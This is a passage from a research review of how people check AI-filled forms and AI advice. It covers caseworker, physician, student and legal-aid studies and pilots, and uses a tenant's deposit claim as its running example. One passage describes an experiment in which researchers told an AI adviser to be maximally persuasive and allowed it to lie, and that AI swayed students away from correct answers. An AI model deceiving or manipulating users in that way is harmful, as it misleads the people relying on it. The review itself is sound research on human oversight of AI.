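| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The last column gives *c*. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, while sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers. Even with sources alone, participants accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, partly because many never opened a link. The links in the experiment were genuine and mostly accurate, which a real system can't guarantee.

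People look at evidence more often when it is on the same page. *Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants relied mainly on the evidence, whether or not they were given an explanation. Participants could click to open two passages beside each claim. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the experiment, 64% of them opened both passages for every claim.

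*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to checking a form. A model had filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding, for each of three news articles on endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. Some participants checked the answers against the full article, some against the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant, and some against a model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

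Participants with the three paragraphs were faster than those with the full article and about as accurate. Those with the model's explanation were also faster, but they missed more errors. For complicated answers, some evidence suggested that the full article was safer than either the paragraphs or the explanation. Irons and colleagues planted errors that contradicted the article, such as saying that a study took place in Canada when it took place in Scotland. A reader can catch that by comparing two place names. The error at question 4 is harder to see because nothing in the tenant's account contradicts it.

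### Highlights that make a wrong answer look right

In highlighted chain of thought (HoT), a model marks the key facts in a question and the matching facts in its answer. *HoT* (2025) reports a test in which 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and the students had at most two minutes for each.

With highlights, students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They accepted 84% of the right answers, up from 79%, but caught 55% of the wrong ones, down from 72%. Highlights therefore reduced underreliance and increased overreliance. Scores varied widely between students, so the exact size of both effects is uncertain.

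At these rates, highlights would reduce total errors after review if the model were wrong less than about a quarter of the time, as most current models would be on simple questions. But more of the model's own mistakes would remain, and a designer who cares mainly about one decisive answer, such as question 4, might reasonably decide against highlights.

The students were also poor reviewers in both conditions. If they had checked a model that was wrong 5% of the time, the error rate after review would have been 17% with highlights and about 22% without, so leaving the answers alone would have been better. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because people might well reject fewer right answers from a model that was usually correct. But rejecting right answers also limited the law students' gains.

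Citations can mislead doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with passages from medical sources. They rated whether the passages supported the AI's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

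In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the passages supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random, so some physicians may have rated a passage as supportive because they already found the AI's answer convincing. The numbers are also small. Still, a tenant could easily make the same mistake by reading "I told him" as support for "in writing".

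### From law students to tenants

The law students in these trials read about other people's disputes. A tenant knows the facts of her own dispute, but she hasn't had 80 minutes of training in what question 4 means, and she has a reason to prefer the answer that doubles the money she would receive. Neither legal trial shows how these differences would affect how many errors she catches.

Her account is also so short that highlighting the source would save her little searching, whereas the Default Assistant helped most when reviewers had to find one fact in dozens of pages. A highlight could still help if it drew her attention to the gap between her words and the question, but the trials did not test highlights designed for that.

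*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for lawyers that compares a summary of sworn testimony with the transcript and marks claims that lack support. In one example, the summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The testimony supports the amount but not the type of policy, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient. The same check on question 4 could show that the tenant's account supports "gave the landlord your new address" but not "in writing". Farzi and colleagues did not test the tool on users.

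None of these experiments tested inference flags, and a limited search found no controlled trial that isolates the effect of using them on a legal form. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that research on legal AI in general comes out slowly while the tools change quickly.

It also describes a test of automatic warnings about faulty citations in legal briefs. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A tenant who saw that many false warnings might soon stop reading them. Flagging every inference avoids this kind of false warning because the flags aren't meant to show which answers are wrong.

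A trial could measure the effect of such flags fairly cheaply. Researchers could give three groups of tenants the same completed deposit form, with a false yes at question 4. One group would see no flags, another would see flags on all eight answers, and the third would see flags only on the three inferred answers. The researchers would need to count the tenants who corrected the false answer and those who changed a true one.

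## Experiments with wrong suggestions

The study closest to that trial is about food benefits. Nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) and many other programmes, so they often face rules they only partly know. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 of these caseworkers a test in which some of the suggested answers were deliberately wrong.

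### 125 caseworkers and a fallible chatbot

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the programme. In one, a client over 60 who receives disability or retirement benefits wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The rules allow this deduction for her but not for a younger client without a disability.

A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer with reasons, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had collected the suggestions from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in advance. For each question, they kept the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one, if the models had produced any wrong ones. They set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%, by choosing which suggestions to show.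 The results therefore depend less on how good any one model was in 2025.

Caseworkers got 49% of the answers right without suggestions. Suggestions from the best chatbots (96% to 100% accurate) raised this by 27 percentage points, to 76%. Even the worst chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) raised it by eight points.

These averages don't show the harm that wrong suggestions did. The table covers the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers received a wrong suggestion.

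| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Gosciak and colleagues describe the drop on easy questions as about two-thirds, though the table's figures give 60%. Four questions are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also sorted questions by the control group's accuracy, which probably slightly exaggerates that group's lead on the easy ones. But accuracy on medium questions fell by almost the same proportion. Many caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would have got right without the wrong suggestions.

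After the test, caseworkers estimated how accurate their chatbot had been. Their estimates had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They said they had followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their actual rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Caseworkers who had accepted more of the earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

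In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, expertise gave some protection against wrong AI suggestions. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestion were wrong less often on the same questions. Highlighting text in the material had no notable effect on overreliance.

### The underreliance plateau

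Caseworkers' scores fell further behind the chatbots' scores as the chatbots improved, even though a caseworker who copied every suggestion would have scored as well as the chatbot.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Average accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–73% | 63% | 57% | 6 points |
| 80–93% | 87% | 73% | 14 points |
| 96–100% | 98% | 76% | 22 points |

Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct still got only 65% right. Existing tools are already accurate enough for this to matter. Nava's policy chatbot, which is separate from its form-filling assistant, answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. The researchers consider failing to use correct suggestions a much larger problem than accepting wrong ones, at least as chatbots improve.

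The same people can trust a chatbot too much and too little because both mistakes happen when they can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. A reviewer who accepts 70% of a model's yes/no answers without knowing which are right will accept 70% of the wrong answers and reject 30% of the right ones. If she becomes more trusting and accepts 90%, she spoils only 10% of the right answers but also corrects only 10% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers she corrects (*c*) always equals the share of right answers she spoils (*f*). Changing her general level of trust therefore reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, and she can reduce both only if something helps her see which answers are wrong.

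### Putting the results into the review formula

The experiment gives values for *c* and *f*, the two human rates in the review formula, *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Caseworkers reached the right answer after 18.5% of wrong suggestions, so *c* is about 0.19. Across all the questions in the study, they gave a wrong answer after 21% of right suggestions, so *f* is about 0.21. On the 35 questions in the first table, which were harder than average, *f* was 0.27. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures the same two rates in a task with two possible answers and calls them "corrective override" and "detrimental override".

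The formula was designed for yes/no questions, but it also works here as long as *c* excludes people who replaced one wrong answer with another. Using it to predict other cases requires the further assumption that *c* and *f* stay the same whatever the chatbot's accuracy. In this experiment they nearly did. With *c* at 0.185 and *f* at 0.213 throughout, the formula gives accuracies of 56%, 71% and 77% for the three groups of chatbots, and the caseworkers scored 57%, 73% and 76%. This is not an independent test, because the values come from the same caseworkers. But the formula does explain the plateau, because the error rate after review approaches *f* as *e* approaches zero. Caseworkers with these values of *c* and *f* would not get past about 79% accuracy however good the chatbot became.

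By the formula, reviewing a model that is wrong on 5% of questions helps only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. For the caseworkers, this ratio (*c*/*f*) was about 0.9. If they corrected and introduced errors at the same rates when reviewing such a model, the error rate would rise from 5% to 24%.

A tenant reviewing the deposit claim would probably do much better than that. She has to remember what she did, whereas the caseworkers had to recall rules without looking them up. They also had to choose an answer every time, while an answer already in a form stays there unless somebody changes it. This should reduce *f* considerably, but probably *c* as well. The suggestions in the experiment had no citations, and the wrong ones were the most convincing available. Also, 37% of the caseworkers failed a difficult attention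 check, although their results were similar to everyone else's.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). In the most successful condition, participants who saw the model's explanation of its answer agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. This recovery rate was 4.4 times the rate at which they disagreed with right answers (10.8%). Explanations increased overreliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions. They may have helped here because a reader can check the steps of a logical argument against the puzzle.

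The model in that experiment was right only 60% of the time, so review needed a ratio of 1.5 to be worthwhile. If the same people reviewed a model that was wrong 5% of the time in the same way, they would raise the error rate to about 13%. Their review would break even with a model that was wrong on roughly 18% of questions. The law students in the Default Assistant trial had a ratio of around 15, probably helped by being able to look up the answer in files.

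For simple extraction, the required ratio can be very high. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports a developer's audit of forms that a model filled in from healthcare calls. Human experts rechecked every field in a sample of the calls and corrected between 0.12% and 0.17% of the fields. At the higher rate, an ordinary reviewer would have to be nearly 600 times as likely to correct a wrong field as to spoil a right one for review to fix more errors than it introduced. A website with similarly accurate extraction should probably ask the tenant to review its inferences instead.

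### Wrong entries in a form

In *OmniFill*, Aveni, Fox and Hartmann (2023) watched 18 people fill in forms with a browser extension built on GPT-3.5. The extension suggests entries based on text the user has selected on other web pages and on earlier forms. The user can accept each suggestion or type something else. The participants collected contact details for schools, then tidied up phone numbers and T-shirt sizes in a mock staff directory.

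For 16 participants, the extension suggested replacing a badly formatted phone number with another badly formatted one. Fifteen of them accepted such a suggestion at least once, and nine did so repeatedly. Participants often accepted the number because it was closer to what they wanted, then edited it. Counting clicks on "accept" would therefore overstate overreliance, and the better measure is what the form contains when the user saves it. Two participants did save a wrong suggestion, and one of them said, "Oh, yeah, sure. Why not?" The suggestion duplicated a phone number in a field that should have stayed empty.

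The school forms are a closer parallel to question 4. For 15 of the 18 participants, OmniFill at least once suggested the grades a school taught when the selected text did not state them. Most of these guesses were right, because American schools mostly follow a few standard patterns. Only one participant explicitly rejected such a guess, after selecting so little text that the missing information was obvious. Another accepted "K-5" for a school that also taught sixth grade, and noticed the mistake only when the suggestion later changed. The rejection is encouraging for the deposit claim, since a tenant can reread her 43 words in seconds.

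Participants also drew conclusions from blanks. One couldn't find a principal's name, so they selected an assistant principal's name instead, and they stopped looking when OmniFill suggested nothing for the "Principal" field. A blank at question 4 could have the same effect if the website doesn't ask the tenant directly.

Ten participants were concerned about the tool's accuracy in real-life use. Many participants expected to notice obvious errors but thought they might miss wrong information inserted into a form. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans. Many said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. The survey did not observe whether they do, and people may overstate their good habits in surveys.

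*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that merely having access to AI advice almost eliminated participants' willingness to withhold an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. People may therefore rarely use an "I'm not sure" button on a page where the model has already answered yes.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

A website could ask the tenant question 4 before showing her the model's answer. *Show me the evidence* classes this as a design that makes people consider the evidence themselves, rather than one that tells them how reliable the system is. The idea is attractive because the caseworkers got three-quarters of the easy questions right when they saw no suggestion. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which making people deliberate reduced overreliance, though users rated these designs less favourably.

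People who have already answered a question themselves can still be swayed by bad advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. The students then received an AI's advice on five of them. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth of these questions was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always supported the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to that answer.

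| Form of advice | Students saw the correct answer after each question | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

An answer on a review page is more like the hint than the conversation, in which the AI was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie. But even the hint, a single unsupported sentence, led about one student in six to abandon a correct answer they were nearly certain of. Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the advice, so it can't show how many more would have been wrong if they had seen the advice first.

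Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust an AI that had been wrong four times. But when the AI had given four right answers in conversation, two-thirds of the students with the same feedback then accepted a wrong one. A good form-filling model is like the AI that had been right, because its rare errors follow a long run of correct answers. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. A tenant is unlikely to get any feedback before the hearing.

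Asking first also creates disagreements that somebody has to resolve. Suppose a tenant answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly and the model answers 95% correctly, with independent errors. They will disagree on 14% of the questions, including nine-tenths of those the model gets wrong. But the model will be right in about two-thirds of the disagreements, so a tenant who always keeps her own answer will be wrong more often than the model. When they disagree, the website should therefore take her through a highlight review of that question instead of just asking which answer she prefers.

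### Confidence scores and marks of uncertainty

A confidence score is meant to show people which answers need their attention. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites one recent laboratory study in which signs of uncertainty reduced overreliance and another in which confidence-based highlighting helped users catch errors.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. When the marks applied to relations within the answer, people clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches, apparently using the marks as a substitute for checking.

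If ten answers each have a 90% chance of being right, about one will be wrong, but even a well-calibrated score does not show which one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but, for this reason, did not improve their decisions. Gosciak and colleagues add that scores may not improve accuracy when people and models make similar mistakes. If the tenant and the model both take "told" to mean a text message, a score of 90% will probably reassure her.

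Many confidence scores are also badly calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and were lower, ranging from 135% to 243%, when they appeared as a user's answers. A website that prompts its model for a confidence score will therefore tend to get an inflated figure.

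Marking only the uncertain answers may also lead users to assume that somebody has checked the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns of this and presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages. The method gives its lowest uncertainty scores to false statements that a model repeats consistently, so the yes at question 4 could go unmarked.

### Warnings and the trust they cost

A warning is easier to add than any of these measures. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared GPT-4o's unmodified advice with three modified versions. One added a disclaimer, another highlighted uncertain words, and the third gave guidance without stating the answer directly. The 400 participants each answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice, which could be good or bad.

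The changes reduced overreliance but generally also made people follow less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's decisions about when to rely on the model, and only on the LSAT questions. Withholding the direct answer helped people rely on themselves when they should, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting uncertain words had the smallest effect on reliance, and participants liked it less than the plain advice. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made a good decision.

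Warnings can also fail completely. Jones and colleagues told students that the AI adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. The second experiment gave no feedback and ended with a question the student was unsure about. On that question, 89% of students still adopted the AI's answer after it had been wrong four times in a row, compared with 90% after it had been right four times.

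A warning that leads reviewers to reject more wrong answers may also lead them to reject more right ones. Suppose a reviewer can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a warning lowers the share she accepts from 80% to 70%. If the model is wrong on 5% of yes/no questions, then for every 1,000 answers she will correct five more errors and spoil 95 more right answers. Gosciak and colleagues also say that a warning could reduce trust in accurate suggestions and so deepen the underreliance plateau.

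A specific warning should cause less doubt about correct answers. "Check that you gave your address in writing, because a conversation does not count" gives the tenant a fact to compare with her memory and no reason to doubt the date she moved out. The lawyer who writes the tree can place this warning beside question 4 without knowing what the model will answer. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that perhaps caseworkers should not use a chatbot at all for questions with serious consequences, such as those about eligibility.

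## Pilots in benefits and legal aid offices

Nava's Form-Filling Assistant has a similar limit. It can draft an application for public benefits, but only a caseworker may decide whether the client is eligible or submit the form. Caseworkers at the Riverside County Children and Families Commission in California used it with real families in the first half of 2026. Their pilot is the closest thing so far to a highlight review in daily office work.

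### How the Riverside tool fills in a form

Riverside's frontline staff spend about half their time on benefit applications, according to Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the 'human relationship' with clients* (2025). Much of that time is spent retyping, because families apply for one programme at a time and give the same details at each visit. A caseworker using the AI agent enters the client's name and the application's web address, and the agent looks up the client in the county's case management system.

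According to Nava's *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers*, the agent lists the information it is likely to lack before filling in anything, and the caseworker can supply it or skip the list for now. The agent then works through the form in its own browser. If it reaches a missing answer it should not guess, such as income or a Social Security number, it pauses and asks. The caseworker can stop it or take over the browser at any time. At the end, the agent shows every field with a label giving the source of the entry and, if the agent inferred it, the reason.

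These labels separate extraction from inference. Ordinary code could make part of that distinction without the model, by checking whether an entry exactly matches one in the county's records. But a correct label can still mislead. If the county has an old phone number on file, the label will correctly show the county as the source, and the caseworker will have little reason to ask about it.

An early version of the tool made an error much like the one at question 4 of the deposit claim. Nava's *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools* reports that the agent saw that a client had a mailing address and answered "No" to a question about whether the client was homeless. Caseworkers told Nava that this was a bad assumption. A homeless person may collect mail at a relative's flat or a shelter. The example shows that trained staff can catch a plausible false inference, but not how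 often they do, because Nava would not have heard about the ones that every caseworker missed.

### What the staff asked for

Nava's designers first displayed the agent's running commentary in the chat, expecting this to make the tool transparent. It confused caseworkers more than it reassured them, and Route Fifty reports that staff found it distracting while they were talking to a client. The commentary now sits in a folded panel that caseworkers can open if something looks wrong. The pilot also led to the list of missing information, which lets a client start looking for a medical record at the beginning of a meeting instead of learning halfway through that the form needs one.

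Staff disliked the agent's technical vocabulary too, so Nava changed "Executing the Fill action" to "Filling in the address field". Nava also stopped the agent from writing "I am missing information", because the first person makes it unclear who is responsible for the application.

Nava found it harder to decide how often the agent should ask for approval. Caseworkers said they would not want a tool that gave them more to enter and review, and Nava worried that constant requests would lead to "rubber stamping", in which a tired caseworker accepts everything. The agent therefore asks for confirmation sparingly and leaves most of the checking to the end. Nava's *Form-Filling Assistant*, the description published with the open-source code, still states that "the caseworker approves every step", which could mislead an agency that takes it literally.

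### The missing results

Twenty staff in public-facing roles were due to test the assistant over four months, from February to June 2026. Nava presented the results at an online event on 27 August, where its own staff and two people from the county were due to speak (Nava, 2026). A search found no published figures from the pilot for errors caught at review, fields corrected or time saved. The public evidence on time is a statement by a designer at Nava, the assistant's developer, that caseworkers in earlier usability tests reported significant savings, but the statement gives no figure.

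Nava counts how often caseworkers press "Stop" or "Take control" and treats the counts as signs of trust and accuracy. The counts are hard to interpret because a caseworker may press "Stop" when the client asks a question, and won't press either button if they miss a false "No". A month with few interruptions could mean that the agent was accurate or that caseworkers had stopped checking its answers.

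Nava has published more about its policy chatbot, which answers caseworkers' questions about programme rules. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. They typed an average of 14 questions each, or one a week, and use declined over time. In the survey, 40% of respondents were keen to recommend it. The net promoter score, which is the share of keen respondents minus the share of unenthusiastic ones, was 11, so about 29% were unenthusiastic.

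The headline finding, a 40% average improvement in accuracy, came from the separate experiment with 125 caseworkers and hypothetical questions, not from the 14-week pilot. Chen and colleagues call the pilot's results promising but inconclusive on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs less burdensome, because the sample was small and fewer people answered the final survey. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* omits that caution in its summary of the evaluation and credits the tool with reducing the effort of learning the rules.

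The pilot gave clearer evidence of why caseworkers did or didn't use the chatbot. According to Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), they trusted it more than a web search because every answer listed its sources. Some ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot about the chatbot. Others feared passing on outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on each answer. A date would be just as useful on the form-filling tool's source labels, where it would show that the phone number was old.

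### Two prototypes for tenants in San Bernardino

Stanford's Legal Design Lab worked with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, also in California, on two prototypes that students built in 2024 and 2025. Neither had been used with real clients when the lab described them, so the evidence comes from invented cases and from staff who tried the tools.

The first system interviews tenants who want help with a housing problem, then passes a summary and the full transcript to the intake staff, who make the decision. Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) compared the system with human experts on 16 scenarios. It agreed with them on eligibility in about 90%, differing on one or two, and never turned away an eligible tenant. That result is reassuring about the design, which sends doubtful cases to a person, but 16 scenarios are too few to establish that wrongful rejections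 are rare. Even if every scenario had involved an eligible tenant, a system that wrongly rejected 17% of eligible tenants would still reject none of the 16 about one time in 20.

The reviewing attorneys found a subtler fault in the summary for a tenant who faced eviction and had mould in the flat. The summary concentrated on the eviction and did not point out a possible claim about the mould. A reviewer who checks such a summary statement by statement can miss the omission, because every statement may be true. The reviewer could catch it by reading the transcript. The chatbot also asked a tenant whether the court had set a date for an eviction hearing, though the tenant had already given the date.

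Intake staff wanted to know how they could be sure the chatbot had understood the client's story. In response, the lab recommended that staff read key facts back to the client during a pilot, for example by asking whether a three-day notice really arrived on 1 January. The lab also recommended starting with calls that arrive after hours or when the hotline is full, reviewing transcripts about once a week, logging errors, and always giving the client a button to reach a person.

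The second prototype writes letters for tenants with disabilities who need an exception to a landlord's rules, such as permission to keep a service dog in a building that bans pets. It interviews the tenant for 10 to 15 minutes, then drafts the letter in seconds. In Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025), attorneys judged the drafts 80% to 90% ready to send. They changed phrasing they would not normally use, and wanted the letter to mention that the tenant could provide a doctor's note. One earlier version repeated the same apology and question after the tenant had answered, and another offered to email the landlord, although it could not send email.

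"80% to 90% ready" describes how much editing is left, not how many statements are false. A letter could need only one correction, even if the error is the name of the disability. The lab recommended that attorneys log every error and required change, which would produce a more useful number. Its estimate that the tool would save 1.5 to 2.5 hours of staff time per client is a projection, because nobody had yet used the tool on real cases.

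### Why a comparison group matters

A trial at Colorado's unemployment agency shows how a pilot can mislead the people who run it. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for adjudicators, the officials who decide whether people who have lost their jobs qualify for benefits. It suggests points to follow up and drafts questions for the worker or the employer. Eight adjudicators tested it on past claims, working one week with the tool and one week without it, in random order. The agency's quality team then compared the resulting questionnaires without knowing which ones had been written with the tool.

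All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. The quality team also tended to prefer the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, with the rest tied. But access to the tool saved adjudicators an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and did not measurably improve their work.

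The quality team also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote *without* the tool during the trial to the originals in the old files, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, had no backlog, or taken more care because they knew that others would read their work. A pilot that only compared questionnaires from before and after the tool was introduced would have credited the software with this improvement.

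The adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, almost never discarded it, and generally improved it. Magesh and colleagues see no evidence of overreliance. Heavy editing is a good sign, but the trial did not count wrong statements in the drafts, so it gives no value for *c*, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer corrects. Other pilots rely even more on impressions. In Code for America's *Shoulder to Shoulder*, caseworkers in Washington, DC, tried a browser extension for four weeks. Processing time fell by about 13%, but the evidence of better accuracy came from the caseworkers' own reports in weekly surveys.

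Pilots are still the best way to learn that running commentary distracts people in meetings, that occasional users forget a chatbot, or that a mailing address can produce a false "No". Laboratory participants have no client across the desk and no case system to consult. But a pilot alone can't show how many errors nobody noticed. If caseworkers correct 30 wrong fields, the tool may have made 33 mistakes or 100.

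An agency could estimate the total by keeping the agent's original entries and having a second person check them without seeing the caseworkers' corrections. If the caseworkers find *a* errors, the second reviewer finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same errors, then the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*

If the caseworkers found 30 errors, the second reviewer found 40, and 24 of these were found by both, the estimated total would be 50. The caseworkers would have caught 60% of the errors, and about four would have been missed by everyone. This estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same plausible but wrong inferences, the true total is higher. The stored entries could also be used to calculate *f*, the share of right answers that caseworkers changed to wrong ones.

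### A trained helper or the applicant alone

In Riverside and San Bernardino, staff check the model's work, whereas members of the public use JusticeBot on their own. A search found no study that gave the same model-filled forms to both kinds of reviewer, so the table compares them by what each knows, using the deposit claim and the two input mistakes described earlier.

| Error | Tenant alone | Helper reading the file | Helper talking to the tenant |
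|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes "I told him" for written notice | Knows how she gave the address, but may not realise that writing matters | Can see the gap, but can't fill it | Can settle it with one question |
| The tenant leaves out the landlord's list of deductions | Knows about the list, but may think that it doesn't count | Sees no sign of it | Can ask whether any letters arrived |
| The tenant paid $300 too little in February | Knows what she paid, but believes that it was allowed | Sees no sign of it without bank records | Can ask about the payment and apply the rule |

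Much of a helper's value comes from the conversation with the client. As the third column shows, offices that plan to save time by having staff check forms after the client has gone home risk losing that value. For the same reason, the intake staff's idea of reading facts back to the client is a good one.

Helpers also have the advantage of seeing many forms. A caseworker who has seen the mailing-address mistake once can look for it in the next application and tell the developer, while a tenant may file only one deposit claim in her life. But repetition can dull attention, and caseworkers in the experiment on wrong suggestions accepted many of them despite their experience. Helpers also have different incentives from clients, who, as Nava points out, live with the consequences of what the agent does even though the caseworker is responsible for it.

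A tenant on her own also needs text she can understand. Answers from Nava's chatbot averaged a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, which is above the recommended 8th grade but much easier than the policy manuals. A caseworker can put the answers into simpler words for a client, but a user without a caseworker has to rely on the text on the screen.

Software can take over some routine checks. Civic Tech Chat's *Six Weeks to Launch* describes a service that Nava built in Pennsylvania to catch bad document uploads before they reach a caseworker. That leaves staff more time for questions that depend on a client's circumstances.

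There will not be enough helpers for everyone. The San Bernardino office serves 9,000 to 10,000 people a year through its hotline, and an estimated 15,000 more calls never get through. Even some clients who reach an attorney leave with a template and write their own demand letter. The letter can be incomplete, and the attorney doesn't always have time to review it thoroughly. A model's draft would give such a client the legal citations and the right structure. But it could also add a false statement about her, and she might be the only person to read the letter before it goes to the landlord.

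## Studies of user control: who decides what the form says

That client can change any sentence in the letter before she sends it. The tenant in the deposit claim can likewise edit all eight answers on a review page. Whether this gives her control over what the form says depends on several things that researchers could test separately.

To control what the form says, a user first has to see that the program chose an answer for her. A researcher could test this by hiding the page and asking which answers she gave and which the program supplied. She also has to understand the choice, so the researcher could ask her what would happen if the answer to question 4 were no. Finally, refusing the answer has to be easy. If keeping a yes takes one click, but changing it means finding an edit button and going back through three screens, many hurried people will keep it.

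Finally, user agency includes keeping one's own account of events. The user typed "I told him where I live now", and the software entered this in her claim as written notice. If she later tells the judge that she gave notice in writing because she read it in the claim, the software has changed her testimony as well as her paperwork. A researcher could ask her both before and after the review to describe the events without looking at the form, then compare the two accounts.

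### Feeling in control of a court judgment

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentLens*, studied how much control people feel they have when a model interprets a legal document for them. Their system helps people without legal training read Chinese court judgments. A model turns each judgment into a summary, a timeline, a table of the evidence and a diagram that links the facts to the ruling. An icon beside each item opens the judgment at the relevant paragraph and highlights the text, with the surrounding paragraphs still in view. Users can also ignore the model's versions and read the judgment itself.

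Sixteen people with no legal education each read one 14-page theft judgment as an ordinary PDF and another in JudgmentLens, in varying order. They answered five questions about each judgment.

| Measure | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Workload (out of 7) | 4.61 | 2.96 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Score on the questions (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

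The first three differences are statistically significant and the fourth is not. Participants clearly felt they understood more, but the test can't establish that they did.

They then read a third judgment with the PDF and the chatbot DeepSeek side by side, and rated all three ways of reading.

| Rating out of 7 | PDF | PDF and chatbot | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.50 | 5.06 | 6.19 |
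| Ability to verify | 5.50 | 3.63 | 4.63 |
| Mental and visual burden | 5.69 | 4.50 | 2.69 |

Participants always used the chatbot last and with a different case, so the comparison is rough. They gave the plain PDF the lowest score for control and the highest for verification, even though only the reader interprets a PDF. They seem to have felt in control when the work was easy. A tenant looking at a page of completed answers may likewise feel more in control than one who had to answer all eight questions herself, so users' reports of feeling in control are poor evidence that they have it.

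Chen and colleagues say that they measured perceived control, not the detection of errors. They had checked the summaries and linked passages by hand before the study and did not systematically show participants known mistakes, so the people who gave the high rating had little reason to overrule the system.

They argue that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough if challenging the model takes too much effort, and they advise judging control by how easy it is to use. Users should be able to bypass an interpretation, return to the source, look at other evidence and reach their own conclusion, all in the same place. Users should also be able to tell whether the source states something directly or the model inferred it. At question 4, this would mean a "change" button as prominent as the "keep" button, and a note that the tenant never mentioned writing.

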